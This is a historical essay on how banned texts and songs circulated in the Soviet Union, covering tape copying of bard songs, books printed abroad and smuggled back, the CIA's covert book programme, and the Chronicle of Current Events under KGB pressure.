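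With several masters, a song could reach more people before repeated copying made the sound too bad. Suppose listeners wanted a million copies of one song. The table shows how many generations of copying this would take, where a copy of the master is the first generation and a copy of that copy is the second. The numbers are invented, except for the 245 masters.

| Copies made from each tape | Generations needed from one master | Generations needed from 245 masters |
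|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 11 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 8 | 7 | 4 |

A collector therefore preserved sound quality better by letting eight friends copy a good tape directly than by letting two friends copy it and make the other copies from theirs.

Every recorder added its own hiss. If each copying added the same amount, a tenth-generation tape had ten times the hiss power of a first-generation one, which a listener would hear as roughly twice as loud. Speed errors could do more damage. When the two recorders ran at slightly different speeds, the copy's pitch came out too high or too low, and the next copying could make it worse. Four copyings that each raised the pitch by 3 per cent would raise it by about two semitones in total. Bad machines did much worse, and Smith describes repeated copying that turned a baritone into "a gabbling contralto".

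Some of the noise was already on the original recordings of the bards, which are full of creaking furniture, passing traffic, bottles clinking against glasses, and people laughing or asking for another song. Listeners came to like these sounds. Towards the end of his life Vysotsky recorded songs on good equipment in friends' homes, but Siefert writes that collectors still valued the rough live tapes.

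The songs could survive a lot of bad copying because the words mattered most. Smith describes an untrained voice that pronounced them clearly over a guitar part of little more than bass notes and simple chords. An orchestral recording copied as badly would have lost much of its tone, and hiss would have covered its quiet passages.

A retyped text, by contrast, stayed legible but picked up wrong words, as Akhmatova's *Requiem* did. A tenth-generation tape might be painful to listen to, but it kept the singer's words. A careful reader could often correct a typing error, but nobody with a home recorder could remove the hiss from a tape, so the only remedy was to find a copy closer to the master. Kovner used to borrow a German Grundig recorder from a fellow collector, the physicist Mikhail Kryzhanovsky, because both wanted good copies. In the late 1980s Melodiya itself asked Kryzhanovsky to help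 it issue the complete songs of the leading bards.

A song on tape could still be credited to the wrong singer. In 1973 a Leningrad man called Boris Rakhlin recorded an album of criminals' songs in which he imitated Leonid Utesov, a famous official singer. Voci libere in URSS reports that the album spread across the country as "Utesov's tape", to Utesov's annoyance. People also wrote the words of songs in notebooks and sang them on camping trips, which allowed the same mistakes as retyping.

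### Okudzhava, Vysotsky and Galich

Okudzhava, the pioneer among the three best-known bards, was a war veteran whose father had died in Stalin's terror. He began singing his poems to friends in the late 1950s and joined the Writers' Union in 1961. His songs were about love, mothers and the sadness of war, and rarely dealt directly with politics. Kovner found them astonishing because the approved songs of the time all glorified Soviet power. Vladimir Frumkin, a musicologist who collected and published them, pointed out that Okudzhava had made songs famous without the Composers' Union, publishers, radio, record companies or censors. The songs also circulated in typescript, and Alexander Ginzburg included five of them in the second issue of *Sintaksis* in February 1960.

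Vysotsky was an actor at the Taganka Theatre in Moscow who wrote 500 to 600 songs, many of them about criminals, prison camps and the small humiliations of Soviet life. *Soviet Consumerism Music*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, includes "Trip to the City", in which a villager goes to Moscow with an impossible shopping list from his neighbours. Melodiya issued a few of Vysotsky's safer songs. He also gave hundreds of unauthorised concerts, unannounced and in smaller towns, where officials were less likely to find out in time.

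Alexander Galich, whose song about the Erika typewriter was a magnitizdat hit, had the most to lose. He was a successful screenwriter who belonged to two official unions and had travelled to France to work on a film. His songs attacked Stalin by name and dealt with the camps, ordinary people's anti-Soviet thoughts, and the cowardice of writers who had kept quiet about Boris Pasternak's death.

### Why the authorities put up with the tapes

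In 1965 the KGB searched Kovner's flat. The officers seem to have been looking mainly for typed samizdat, but they also took his tapes of the bards and interrogated him. Two months later they called him in for an "instructive" conversation and returned the tapes, each marked on the back as seized during a search. Kovner lost a teaching job but kept his post at the factory. He later said, "they didn't arrest you for distributing bard songs".

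One explanation is that no law clearly forbade it. Time's *Soviet Union*, an article from the years when Soviet troops were serving in Egypt, reports that the government had not declared magnitizdat illegal. Misha Allen, an émigré in Toronto who had collected more than 700 songs, told the magazine that he knew of no arrests for writing, singing or taping them. But Frumkin told Sargent that a collector could get up to three years. That was the maximum sentence under Article 190-1, the slander law, which did not cover mere possession. A prosecutor might well have used it against someone who copied Galich's songs about Stalin. The accounts probably differ because Frumkin was describing what the law allowed, while Kovner and Allen were describing what the police usually did.

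Bone records were sold, and many of the people who made them lived partly by illegal trade. Collectors of the bards' songs, however, mostly let friends copy tapes for free if they brought their own reels. When the newspaper *Sovetskaya Kultura* attacked Vysotsky, it accused him of profiteering.

Smith went through a large émigré anthology of bard songs and guessed that about a third had already appeared in Soviet publications. Smith found satire in only a few of the lesser-known writers and nothing unpatriotic, and judged at least half the songs weak and forgettable. Allen thought the state probably treated the songs as a safety valve. Still, the anthology had songs about camps, drunkenness and crippled soldiers that no Soviet editor could have printed, so the authorities were tolerating more than harmless entertainment.

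Officials and their families listened too. Aleksandr Zinoviev described leaders' children playing the songs at full volume at the family dacha, while their fathers listened alone and admitted that the singer was right. He was writing satire, but the scene is plausible because the elite could afford recorders more easily than most people. An official with tapes at home had a reason not to start a campaign against them.

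Tapes were also tedious to police because an officer could skim a typescript in minutes but had to play a tape to find out what was on it. Sargent notes that collectors could hide a political song among songs about hiking. Listening to a hundred one-hour tapes would have taken more than two working weeks. Some officials saw the danger. In 1965 the composer Ivan Dzerzhinsky warned that the bards were "armed with magnetic tape" and that this made distribution very easy.

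All three singers' songs spread on tape recorders, which were legal, so the legality of the machines cannot explain why the authorities treated Galich much more harshly than Vysotsky. Galich's lyrics are the likelier reason. In March 1968 he sang the song about Pasternak at an officially approved festival in the Siberian town of Akademgorodok, which drew about 2,000 people over three days. It was his only public concert. An émigré press in Frankfurt printed his songs in 1969 without his permission, and he did not disown the book. The Writers' Union expelled him in December 1971 and the film-makers' union the following year, which ended his career as a screenwriter. In 1974 the authorities forced him to emigrate. He died in Paris in 1977, electrocuted while plugging in a stereo.

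Milder singers also got into trouble. The Party expelled Okudzhava in 1972, a publisher dropped a planned book of his songs, and he did not perform again until the late 1970s. Officials also restricted or closed many of the clubs where amateurs met to sing. These measures affected the few performers and organisers, but not most of the people who copied tapes.

Customs officers were stricter about tapes leaving the country. When Frumkin emigrated in 1974, he handed in his recordings for inspection. The officers returned them after several hours and said he could take them abroad. When he arrived, he found the tapes blank and assumed that customs had demagnetised them. A package of Galich's songs that he had sent separately through the American embassy disappeared. But other emigrants got their tapes through, and in 1977 a Russian-language publisher in Paris used such recordings to issue about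 950 songs on cassette, with four volumes of printed lyrics.

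## Books printed abroad and smuggled back, 1956 to 1991

Emigrants took texts as well as tapes out of the Soviet Union. A publisher in Paris or Frankfurt could work from a faint fifth carbon copy, correct the typing errors and print thousands of clean copies. Getting the books back to Soviet readers was the hard part.

In 1968 Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped to build the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote the essay "Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom". It circulated in typed samizdat copies, was published abroad and then made its way back to Soviet readers. Corti's *The Year 1968 in the History of Samizdat* describes how it reached the West. Someone offered a copy to a Moscow correspondent of The New York Times, who thought it was a forgery and refused it. The dissident historian Andrei Amalrik gave another to Karel van het Reve, the correspondent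 of an Amsterdam newspaper, which printed it in July to little notice. The New York Times published it after all on 22 July, and a Russian newspaper in New York began serialising it two days later. By the end of 1969 émigrés were printing the essay as a brochure and the CIA was distributing it to Soviet readers, according to *United States Government Support of Covert Action Directed at the Soviet Union*, a declassified CIA memo.

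Manuscripts usually left the country with people whom customs officers were unlikely to search closely, such as diplomats, journalists and visiting scholars. Few people had to take this risk, because a publisher needed only one typescript or roll of film. Of the 122 readers in von Zitzewitz's survey, which she analyses in Rebecchini and Vassena's *Reading Russia* (2020), 98 had read tamizdat, but only 11 had passed on texts for publication abroad.

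Paris had YMCA-Press, an old Russian émigré publishing house. In Frankfurt the People's Labour Alliance, known by its Russian initials NTS, published books and the magazine *Grani*, which had printed *Requiem* from a stray copy. Western sympathisers started other presses. Van het Reve set up the Herzen Foundation in Amsterdam in 1969, and Carl and Ellendea Proffer founded Ardis in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in 1971. Edward Kline, who owned a chain of American department stores, helped revive a defunct Russian imprint, the Chekhov Press. Emigrants of the 1970s and 1980s also founded presses. Tatiana Goricheva, the editor whose magazine had lost its footnotes, left Leningrad in 1980 and founded one in Paris.

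Their books went back by post, in travellers' luggage and with sailors. According to the CIA memo, NTS, which the agency funded, printed about 30,000 Russian books a year but passed only about 2,000 to people from the Soviet bloc. In the same year its couriers, mostly foreigners, brought more than 100 texts out. Sending books back was harder because someone had to carry or post every copy, whereas a text had to be smuggled out only once. Soviet readers made up some of the difference by photographing or retyping the books that arrived.

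### Doctor Zhivago

Boris Pasternak's novel *Doctor Zhivago* follows a doctor and poet through the Revolution and the civil war. The magazine *Novyi Mir* rejected it because its spirit was "one of non-acceptance of the socialist revolution". In 1956 Pasternak gave typescripts to several foreigners. One was Sergio D'Angelo, an Italian Communist who worked in Moscow as a journalist and scouted for a Milan publisher, Giangiacomo Feltrinelli. The BBC's *How the CIA secretly published Dr Zhivago* quotes D'Angelo's account of the handover, in which Pasternak said, "You are hereby invited to watch me face the firing squad." A week later D'Angelo flew to East Berlin with the typescript, and nobody searched his luggage. Feltrinelli, also a Communist, defied both Moscow and the Italian party by publishing the novel in Italian in November 1957.

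An Italian translation of *Doctor Zhivago* was of little use to Soviet readers. In January 1958 British intelligence sent the CIA two rolls of film showing the pages of the Russian text, as Pruitt (2022) recounts in *When the CIA Used 'Dr. Zhivago' as a Cold War Weapon*. How the British got the text is still unclear. A White House board let the CIA publish it provided that the American government's role stayed hidden. The agency arranged through Dutch intelligence for a publisher in The Hague to print 1,000 copies. The largest batch, 365, went to Brussels, which was holding a world's fair, and the rest went to CIA headquarters and five other European cities, according to Neal's (2015) review of *The Zhivago Affair* in the agency's journal.

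Belgium had given visas to 16,000 Soviet visitors. Russian émigré Catholics handed them the novel in a curtained-off part of the Vatican's pavilion. Some visitors tore off the blue linen covers and stuffed the pages into their pockets, and the covers soon littered the fairgrounds. A CIA statement (2014) puts the number of copies given out at 355, or about one for every 45 Soviet visitors. The edition was full of typographical errors and incomplete passages, according to RFE/RL, the American broadcaster. The publisher in The Hague had not asked Feltrinelli's permission, and Feltrinelli threatened to sue.

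In October 1958 Pasternak won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and the Soviet authorities forced him to renounce it. People have long suspected that the CIA printed *Doctor Zhivago* to make him eligible. The 99 documents released on the CIA's page about the novel give no sign of this, and the agency sent no copies to the Swedish Academy, according to Literary Hub's *The CIA Scheme That Brought*. The prize made Soviet readers far more curious about the book than 355 copies could have.

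The CIA then printed at least 9,000 miniature paperback copies of *Doctor Zhivago* at its own headquarters, under the name of a fictitious French publisher. It set aside 2,000 for a youth festival in Vienna in 1959. Soviet minders reportedly told their students, "Take it, read it, but by no means bring it home." Some copies reached the Soviet Union anyway, including one that customs officers seized and that ended up in the banned-books section of what is now the Russian State Library. A respondent to von Zitzewitz's survey who entered Moscow State University in 1966 recalled that *Doctor Zhivago* was the first samizdat anyone lent them, and that they had it for one night. Soviet readers could not buy the novel legally until 1988.

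### The trial of Sinyavsky and Daniel

The authorities had vilified Pasternak in the press but had not put him on trial. They were harsher with two younger writers, Andrei Sinyavsky and Yuli Daniel, who had carried the coffin lid at Pasternak's funeral in 1960. Sinyavsky, a respected literary critic, also published satirical fiction in the West from 1959 under the name Abram Tertz. Daniel, a translator, did the same under the name Nikolai Arzhak. In Daniel's best-known story, the government declares a day on which citizens may murder one another. Hélène Peltier, a French naval attaché's daughter who had studied with Sinyavsky in Moscow, took the two writers' manuscripts out of the country.

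The KGB arrested Sinyavsky and Daniel in September 1965. Publishing abroad was not a crime in itself, so the prosecutors charged them under Article 70, which required proof of a subversive purpose. They tried to prove it largely by quoting the men's fictional characters as if the authors were speaking. Both men pleaded not guilty, which was unusual in a political trial. In February 1966 the court sentenced Sinyavsky to seven years in a labour camp and Daniel to five.

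The state could do nothing to a press in Paris, so it punished the authors it could reach. The sentences must have frightened other writers, but they also gave foreign publishers a new subject. Alexander Ginzburg, the former editor of *Sintaksis*, compiled a "White Book" of documents on the trial, and NTS printed it in Frankfurt in 1967. In January 1968 a Moscow court sent Ginzburg to a camp, along with three others, one of whom had helped with the typing. By an estimate Corti gives, at least 700 people signed petitions for them, and many of the signers lost their jobs. Sinyavsky emigrated to Paris in 1973 and founded a magazine there, also called *Sintaksis*.

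### The Gulag Archipelago

Alexander Solzhenitsyn was a former camp prisoner, and in 1962 *Novyi Mir* printed his short novel about one day in a prisoner's life. *The Gulag Archipelago*, a history of the camp system based partly on the testimony of 227 witnesses, was too dangerous for any Soviet magazine to print. Solzhenitsyn wrote it in secret, hid typescripts with friends, and got a microfilm of it to the West in 1968. He then delayed publication because it would have endangered the people who had helped him.

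In August 1973 the KGB interrogated Elizaveta Voronyanskaya, who had typed Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago* in Leningrad, for about five days. She told them where a copy was hidden and died soon afterwards, apparently by hanging herself. Once the KGB had the text, holding it back no longer protected anyone, so Solzhenitsyn told his representatives in the West to publish. YMCA-Press published the first volume in Paris at the end of December. In February 1974 the authorities arrested him, stripped him of his citizenship and flew him to West Germany.

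Seizing a typescript could still destroy a work if no other copy existed. In this case the KGB could not reach the microfilm, which preserved the book but did not protect Voronyanskaya. By taking a copy, the KGB also removed the author's main reason for withholding the book.

Soviet readers got hold of *The Gulag Archipelago* quickly despite its length. Students in a Moscow State University hall of residence read the first volume in groups in 1975 and 1976. Another reader kept photographic prints of the book in an overhead cupboard. When von Zitzewitz asked respondents which text had made the strongest impression, 31 named it, far more than named any other work. One man told her the police had charged him with speculation for helping to sell a foreign-printed book. He believed the real reason was the samizdat in his flat and the evidence that he was copying texts, including Solzhenitsyn's.

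### Banned texts on the radio

Many people heard these books on the radio without ever seeing a copy. Radio Liberty, an American station in Munich that the CIA secretly funded until the early 1970s, broadcast to the Soviet Union in 18 languages. In 1968 it combined the samizdat its departments had received into one collection, which held about 3,000 selected documents by the end of 1971. That autumn it started "Letters and Documents", a programme that read samizdat texts in full. Another series, "From the Other Shore", did the same for literary works published by émigré presses.

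Listening was risky, but less so than keeping a typescript at home, and a listener didn't need to know anyone who had one. A young teacher who left Moscow in 1975 said he listened because samizdat never seemed to reach him. In von Zitzewitz's survey, 67 respondents had heard samizdat on foreign stations. Corti concludes that more Soviet citizens heard samizdat on the radio than read it. He worked in the station's samizdat section, so he was hardly neutral, and the state jammed many of the broadcasts. But he is probably right, because one reading could reach thousands of homes at once. The survey doesn't show whether he is, because everyone who answered it had read samizdat.

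Accounts differ on where the station got its texts. The historian Friederike Kind-Kovács wrote that it had agents on both sides of the border. Corti rejects this and says that émigrés and groups such as Amnesty International sent the section its texts, mostly as photocopies. The Soviet press claimed that the station wrote much of its samizdat itself. In 1973 the magazine *Ogonek* accused the station of inventing a dissident political programme that the Herzen Foundation had published three years earlier.

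### The CIA's book programme

*Doctor Zhivago* was a small part of the CIA's work with books. The agency's main book programme ran from July 1956 to September 1991 and distributed up to 10 million items, including periodicals. The fullest account comes from Alfred Reisch, who worked on its Hungarian side in New York from 1960 to 1974 and later studied its surviving records.

The book mailings grew out of an earlier effort to send leaflets by balloon. The Free Europe Committee, the CIA-funded body behind Radio Free Europe, floated more than 50 million leaflets into Czechoslovakia alone. In April 1956 Samuel Walker, who ran the committee's press, and his CIA overseers had the idea of posting books instead. They expected large mailings to swamp the censors. The committee targeted the people who ran the communist states, such as officials, factory managers, journalists and teachers, and the guidelines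 ruled out "total attacks on communism". Reisch writes that the committee posted 6,538 items to five countries in the first month.

Some of the early senders were organisations that existed only on paper. Later the committee persuaded real publishers, libraries and universities, more than 500 of them by the early 1960s, to post books in their own names so that a parcel looked like an ordinary gift. It also sent out catalogues so that people could choose books. Readers' letters convinced the staff that people were short of culture in general more than of arguments against Marx, so they sent dictionaries and books on art and psychology as well as works by George Orwell and Czesław Miłosz.

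George Minden, a Romanian refugee, took over from Walker in 1959 and ran the programme until it closed. He was so secretive that few people outside the programme knew his name. Sowiński's *CIA Covert Book Program* describes how Minden visited his distributors in Europe twice a year, took notes on their finances and feuds, and introduced himself as the head of a private charity that gave away good books.

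The second method was to hand books to visitors. About 55,000 people from Eastern Europe, most of them Poles, travelled to the West in the first nine months of 1957. From January 1958, Polish bookshops, libraries and clubs in London, Paris and other cities offered visitors free books, and within seventeen months 7,261 people had taken nearly 22,000. A distributor in Edinburgh supplied the crews of Polish ships. A Polish showjumping team took home more than 70 books, most of them hidden in the horses' hay. Sowiński also mentions musicians who carried books in violin cases. A copy of Miłosz's *The Captive Mind*, a study of how intellectuals came to serve communism, sold for at least 400 złotys on the Polish black market, though prices later fell as more copies came in.

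At first Minden's programme covered only Eastern Europe and the Soviet Baltic republics. A company attached to Radio Liberty sent books to the rest of the Soviet Union until Minden took over that work in 1975. The Soviet Union then became the main target, to the dismay of the man in charge of Polish books. According to the CIA's *SE Division's Covert Action Program* (1977), about 75 per cent of the 1977 budget for the agency's nine covert projects in the region went on work aimed at the Soviet Union. That year the projects distributed over 250,000 items, about 155,000 of them by hand.

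Minden's totals for 1982, which Reisch reproduces, show both the split between countries and how much depends on what counts as a book.

| Country | Books and journals | Extra copies of particular newspapers, journals and books |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 155,000 | 385,000 |
| Poland | 66,000 | 132,000 |
| Czechoslovakia | 21,500 | 57,000 |
| Hungary | 18,300 | 18,000 |
| Romania | 13,500 | none listed |
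| Bulgaria | 5,000 | none listed |
| Total | 279,300 | 592,000 |

Minden could have claimed 279,300 items or 871,300 for the same year's work. One Russian newspaper accounts for 345,000 of the difference.

### What got through

Minden measured success mainly by the letters his staff received acknowledging a book or asking for another. They counted the letters and translated the best ones for Washington. By the end of 1959 Poles had sent 10,901 replies to about 197,400 items, or one for every 18. Czechoslovaks had sent 1,142 replies to 123,400 items, or one for every 108. Czechoslovaks presumably wanted free books as much as Poles did, so the gap must largely reflect stricter censors and people's fear of writing back.

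Replies became much more common in the 1960s. In 1969 the programme distributed 274,009 items, of which travellers took 104,630 by hand. The rest were posted, and recipients acknowledged 91,834 of them, or 55 per cent. The hand-carried and acknowledged items together made up a little over 70 per cent of the year's total. Censors did not necessarily take all the others, because some recipients must have thought it wiser not to reply. But customs officers could still confiscate a book at the border after a traveller had accepted it in Vienna.

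Minden supposed that some confiscated books passed from the censors to the public through "some ad hoc black market" and didn't think it mattered much how they got there. According to Baldyga's review of Reisch's full study, *Hot Books in the Cold War*, the Military Political Academy in Warsaw once complained that several parcels of books it had ordered from an émigré publisher in Paris had not arrived.

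Informers probably did more damage to some smuggling networks than postal censors did. Polish intelligence had little solid information about Minden's organisation until 1983, when it got some through a Polish bookshop in Paris. It also sent agents posing as envoys of the underground to émigré distributors. Józef Lebenbaum's group in Lund, Sweden, smuggled printing equipment and nearly 60,000 books into Poland between 1976 and 1986, but two of the people it trusted were spies. One delivered several loads safely before the police intercepted a very large one.

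### How far to trust ten million

The figure of ten million comes from a short report Minden wrote as the programme was closing, and a rough check supports it as a count of items sent out. Reisch's totals for July 1956 to June 1973 add up to about 3.2 million. Minden put the rate in his last few years at close to 300,000 a year. Eighteen years at that rate would add 5.4 million, for a total of 8.6 million, and Radio Liberty's separate programme before 1975 would bring it closer to ten. The figure would probably be well above ten million if Minden had counted every newspaper, as in the larger total for 1982. If the 1969 proportions held throughout, roughly seven million items reached an addressee or a traveller.

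Neal gives a lower rate for the final years, "at least 165,000 annually". This may well be the Soviet share alone, because Minden reported that 55 per cent of his 300,000 went to the Soviet Union, which is exactly 165,000.

Nearly everyone who has vouched for the programme had a reason to want it to look large. Minden needed Washington to renew his budget, which in 1990 was $2.7 million for a staff of ten and 316,020 items, or under $9 an item. Reisch, who concluded that the books played a "decisive" role, had worked for Minden. The CIA can present the programme as a success in which no one died. Even the KGB could benefit, because many hostile books coming in justified more officers. In December 1976 its head, Yuri Andropov, warned the Politburo that foreign books and newspapers were causing bad behaviour among students. His warning is stronger evidence that the books were getting into the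 country than that they were changing anyone's mind.

Baldyga, a retired American diplomat, thinks Reisch's evidence passes five tests: how many books went out, whether people read them, whether they changed readers' views, how hard the authorities tried to stop them, and whether they affected the outcome of the Cold War. The evidence is strong on the number of books and the efforts to stop them, and reasonably good on whether people read them. The evidence that the books changed readers' views, let alone the outcome of the Cold War, is mostly letters from people thanking a donor and often asking for more. These letters are a poor guide to the views of recipients who never wrote back. In its 1969 memo, the CIA treated the Soviet campaign against dissident literature as indirect proof that its own books were working. By that reasoning, a harsher crackdown meant the programme was doing better.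 The CIA was more candid in the memo about a Russian newspaper it backed, admitting that it could probably never find out how many Soviet citizens read it or what effect it had.

In 2025 the British journalist Charlie English published a popular history of the programme, focusing on Poland and drawing heavily on interviews with former members of the underground. English credits the books with helping to bring down the Polish regime. In December 2025 the CIA's chief historian objected that much of what English describes belonged to a separate CIA operation supporting the Polish opposition, or was the underground's own work. The historian preferred the accounts by Reisch and another former staff member because they rest on counts and letters. His objection is persuasive partly because it gives the book programme less credit, although he still considered the programme one of the agency's most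 underrated achievements. Historians may never separate the effects of the two operations, because a smuggler in the 1980s might carry Minden's books and someone else's printing equipment in the same van.

The records are worst for the period when the programme was sending most of its books to the Soviet Union. Minden's half-yearly reports after June 1973 are missing. Reisch tried for several years to get them under the Freedom of Information Act but failed, and suspected that Minden had destroyed them. The files on Radio Liberty's Soviet book programme are unavailable too. As a result, Reisch's *Hot Books in the Cold War* (2013) has only about 16 pages on the last seventeen years. The CIA also blacked out most costs in the memos it released. The Federation of American Scientists' *Covert Action Against the Soviet Union, 1969-1970* points to a State Department volume that gives a figure of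 $766,000, apparently the one blacked out of the 1969 memo. That year Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty cost about $32 million, roughly forty times as much.

### Why foreign editions overtook typescripts

Von Zitzewitz writes that from the mid-1970s tamizdat gradually became the most important source of banned literature in the Soviet Union. By then there were more émigré presses, and more Soviet citizens and foreigners were crossing the border. Photocopiers were also easier to access, despite the seals and forms used to control them.

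Printing books abroad saved a lot of typing. The CIA printed 9,000 miniature copies of *Doctor Zhivago*. Typing that many copies of a 400-page novel, at ten hours each, would take about 45 years of full-time work. A typed novel was also several centimetres thick, while publishers could make a smuggled edition small enough for a pocket. Sowiński notes that the print in some was so tiny that readers needed very good eyes or good glasses.

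Printed books were also better to copy from, because a camera or photocopier reproduced their pages without adding a typist's mistakes. Each new book that crossed the border gave readers another clean text to copy. Editors valued these clean texts too. A complete edition of *The Master and Margarita* appeared in Paris in 1967, six years before the full text came out in the Soviet Union, and an émigré edition often became the accepted version of a work.

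Smuggling alone could not have met the demand. Even if all 155,000 books and journals sent to the Soviet Union in 1982 had arrived, there would have been only about one for every 1,700 people. Readers still had to lend and copy them, and many stopped caring where a text had been printed. "It was all samizdat to me", one told von Zitzewitz. Another remembered photocopies of foreign editions, including poems by Osip Mandelstam with his widow's corrections on the pages. Mandelstam had died in a transit camp in 1938.

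## The Chronicle of Current Events and the KGB, 1966 to 1983

Alexander Ginzburg's White Book on the 1966 trial of Sinyavsky and Daniel led to a second trial. In January 1967 the KGB arrested Ginzburg and three people connected with the typed literary magazine *Phoenix*: its editor, Yuri Galanskov, a contributor, Aleksei Dobrovolsky, and a typist, Vera Lashkova. Their trial, known as the Trial of the Four, took place in January 1968. The court sentenced Galanskov to seven years in a camp and Ginzburg to five. Dobrovolsky, who had testified against them, got two years, and Lashkova got one.

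The authorities held the trial behind closed doors. Bukovsky Archives' *Ginzburg-Galanskov trial* (2016) describes the founding of A Chronicle of Current Events as one response to this secrecy. The archive is an online collection of Party and KGB papers that the former dissident Vladimir Bukovsky copied after the Soviet collapse. By then there was much more to report than one trial. In letters home from the camps, Sinyavsky and Daniel had described far more political prisoners than their friends knew about, while a volume like the White Book took months to compile and covered a single case. The Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin had deported from their homeland, had typed a regular bulletin since 1964, and the Baptists since 1965, but both bulletins circulated mainly among their own people.

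Natalya Gorbanevskaya, a Moscow poet, typed the first issue of the Chronicle, dated 30 April 1968. The United Nations had declared 1968 International Human Rights Year, so she called it *Human Rights Year in the Soviet Union*, with *A Chronicle of Current Events* as the subtitle. Most of the issue was about the Trial of the Four and the people who had protested against it.

The KGB took at most six weeks to find out who was producing the *Chronicle*. On 11 June Andropov sent the Party leaders a copy with a short note, reproduced in Bukovsky Archives' *A Chronicle of Current Events* (2016). The note named Gorbanevskaya, the physicist Pavel Litvinov and the historian Pyotr Yakir as the people preparing and distributing it. Gorbanevskaya nevertheless stayed free for another eighteen months and completed ten issues.

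### How the news travelled

The first typing of each issue produced one top copy and five carbons, according to *The "Chronicle" in Russian* (A Chronicle of Current Events). Other accounts give ten or twelve copies, which probably means two typings. The editors gave each copy to someone they trusted to type it again and pass on the new copies. These people had more or less agreed to retype the Chronicle, whereas a novel spread only if some readers liked it enough to retype it.

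If the first typing produced six copies and everyone who received one typed six more, one round of retyping would bring the total to 42 copies, and a second would bring it to 258. Nobody counted the actual copies, but Caucasian Knot's *"Chronicle of Current Events" is 35* (2003) puts the circulation at "tens and hundreds of copies", which fits one or two rounds of retyping.

The Chronicle took much longer to retype as its issues grew. Early issues had 10 to 20 single-spaced pages and later ones 150 to 200, according to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *A Chronicle of Current Events*, based on material from the Memorial Society in Moscow. If a single-spaced page held 500 words and a practised typist managed 40 words a minute, a 15-page issue would take about three hours and a 200-page issue about 42, nearly as long as a novel would take. Readers probably retyped the later issues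 less often.

The Chronicle could not print an address, so in December 1968 the editors told readers to give any news to the person who had given them their copy, who would pass it back to the next person, and so on until it reached the editors. They warned in *Human Rights Year continues* (1968) that anyone who tried to trace the whole chain would be "taken for a police informer". Because readers dealt only with those next to them in the chain, an ordinary reader who talked to the KGB could name only a few other people.

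The method let the Chronicle report from 34 places after a year and 233 after ten, according to the Russian news site NeMoskva (2024). Over its lifetime it covered 424 political trials, in which the courts convicted 753 people and acquitted nobody.

Accuracy mattered to the editors for legal as well as moral reasons. Article 190-1 punished deliberate falsehoods, so a prosecutor would find it harder to make a case against a bulletin that stuck to facts and corrected its mistakes. The editors wrote in a dry style, mostly avoided comment, and regularly printed a section of corrections. They also had to contend with errors that typists introduced when recopying the bulletin. In the copy of No. 26 that reached the West, one item had the name Rokityansky where it should apparently have had Raketsky. Such an error mattered more than it would in a novel because it attached a real person's name to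 someone else's troubles.

An issue took longer to reach the West than to circulate in Moscow. No. 25, dated 20 May 1972, began to circulate in Moscow on about 19 June, and No. 26 followed on about 24 July. Amnesty International's *A Chronicle of Current Events* (1972) combines the two issues because, it notes, No. 26 had reached the West "unusually quickly".

Émigré publishers printed the Russian text. The NTS publishing house, Posev, was the first, the Herzen Foundation in Amsterdam later reprinted Nos. 1 to 27, and from 1974 Khronika Press in New York printed each new issue. The Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group credits Litvinov and the businessman Edward Kline with founding Khronika Press, while *Samizdat 1968* (Corti, 2018) credits Kline and the exiled physicist Valery Chalidze and dates the founding to 1973. Corti is more likely to be right, because Litvinov was still in Moscow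 in February 1973, refusing to answer the KGB's questions. From the mid-1970s people smuggled the New York editions back into the Soviet Union, and foreign radio stations broadcast the contents.

### Andropov's report and the 121,000 warnings

On 21 December 1970 Andropov sent the Central Committee a four-page analysis, translated in Bukovsky Archives' *Changes in samizdat* (2016). He wrote that samizdat had been mostly fiction five years earlier, but that more than 400 studies and articles on politics, economics and philosophy had appeared since 1965. His officers had identified about 300 people who produced political samizdat, including the Chronicle, in Moscow, Leningrad, Kiev and other cities.

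Andropov said the KGB was prosecuting some of these people and using "prophylactic measures" on others who had come under their influence. He wanted the Party's ideological staff to study the problem and propose ways to counter it. He did not suggest restricting typewriters, carbon paper or typing paper anywhere in the four pages. The closest he came was to ask for suggestions about "the factors that facilitate" samizdat, a phrase that could cover almost anything. The Central Committee discussed samizdat three times in 1971, according to Bukovsky Archives' *The Stalinist void*.

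In "prophylactic" work, KGB officers usually summoned people and told them to stop. Sometimes they involved workmates or had the person criticised at a meeting. The KGB's figures come from *About Some Results of Preventive-Prophylactic Work of the State Security Organs*, a secret report that Andropov sent to the leadership in October 1975.

| | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 | 1971–74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
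| People punished for anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda | 1,601 | 502 | 381 | 348 |
| People given "prophylactic" treatment, all reasons | no central count | no central count | 58,298 | 63,108 |
| Of these, for "politically harmful" expressions | no central count | no central count | 35,316 | 34,700 |
| People punished after earlier "prophylactic" treatment | no central count | no central count | 100 | 50 |

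From 1967 to 1974 the KGB warned 96 people for "politically harmful" expressions for every one punished for anti-Soviet agitation. Only 150 people were punished after an earlier warning, or about one for every 800 warned in those years. This apparently very high success rate includes everyone who went back to samizdat without getting caught, and many of the others may never have planned to do anything more.

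Andropov credited much of the fall in convictions to prophylactic work. In a second memo, *Chairman of the KGB Yuri Andropov's memorandum to the Politburo* (1975), he reported that courts had sentenced 1,416 people for anti-Soviet agitation in 1958 alone. Most of the fall therefore came before 1967. The KGB had no central count of the people it warned in those years, so nobody can compare the trend in warnings with the trend in convictions. Still, the warnings must have discouraged some people from lending or retyping texts, and a modest drop in both could be enough to stop a text from spreading.

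In November 1972 the Politburo let the KGB issue a more formal kind of warning. A Chronicle of Current Events' *KGB warnings* (2019) includes the decree, which the leaders ordered the press not to publish. Officers could officially caution people for acts that "do not carry a criminal penalty", and bring them in by force if they ignored the summons. If the person later committed a crime against state security, the caution went into the case file. The KGB issued 981 cautions in the first two years. The decree helped it deal with typists whose work was hard to fit under either criminal article.

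### Dismissals, diagnoses and exile

People could lose their jobs without a trial. In June 1968 A Chronicle of Current Events described a campaign in Akademgorodok, where Galich had sung that March, to purge the university and institutes of people who had signed protest letters. Galina Gabai, who helped produce No. 11, lost her job at a school for deaf children.

Informers helped the KGB find groups early. Anatoly Chernyaev, a Central Committee official who read Andropov's figures, wrote in *Diary of Anatoly Chernyaev* that the KGB had discovered more than 1,800 groups through "penetration". Andropov's memo puts the number at 1,839 for 1971 to 1974, but doesn't show how many of these groups had anything to do with samizdat.

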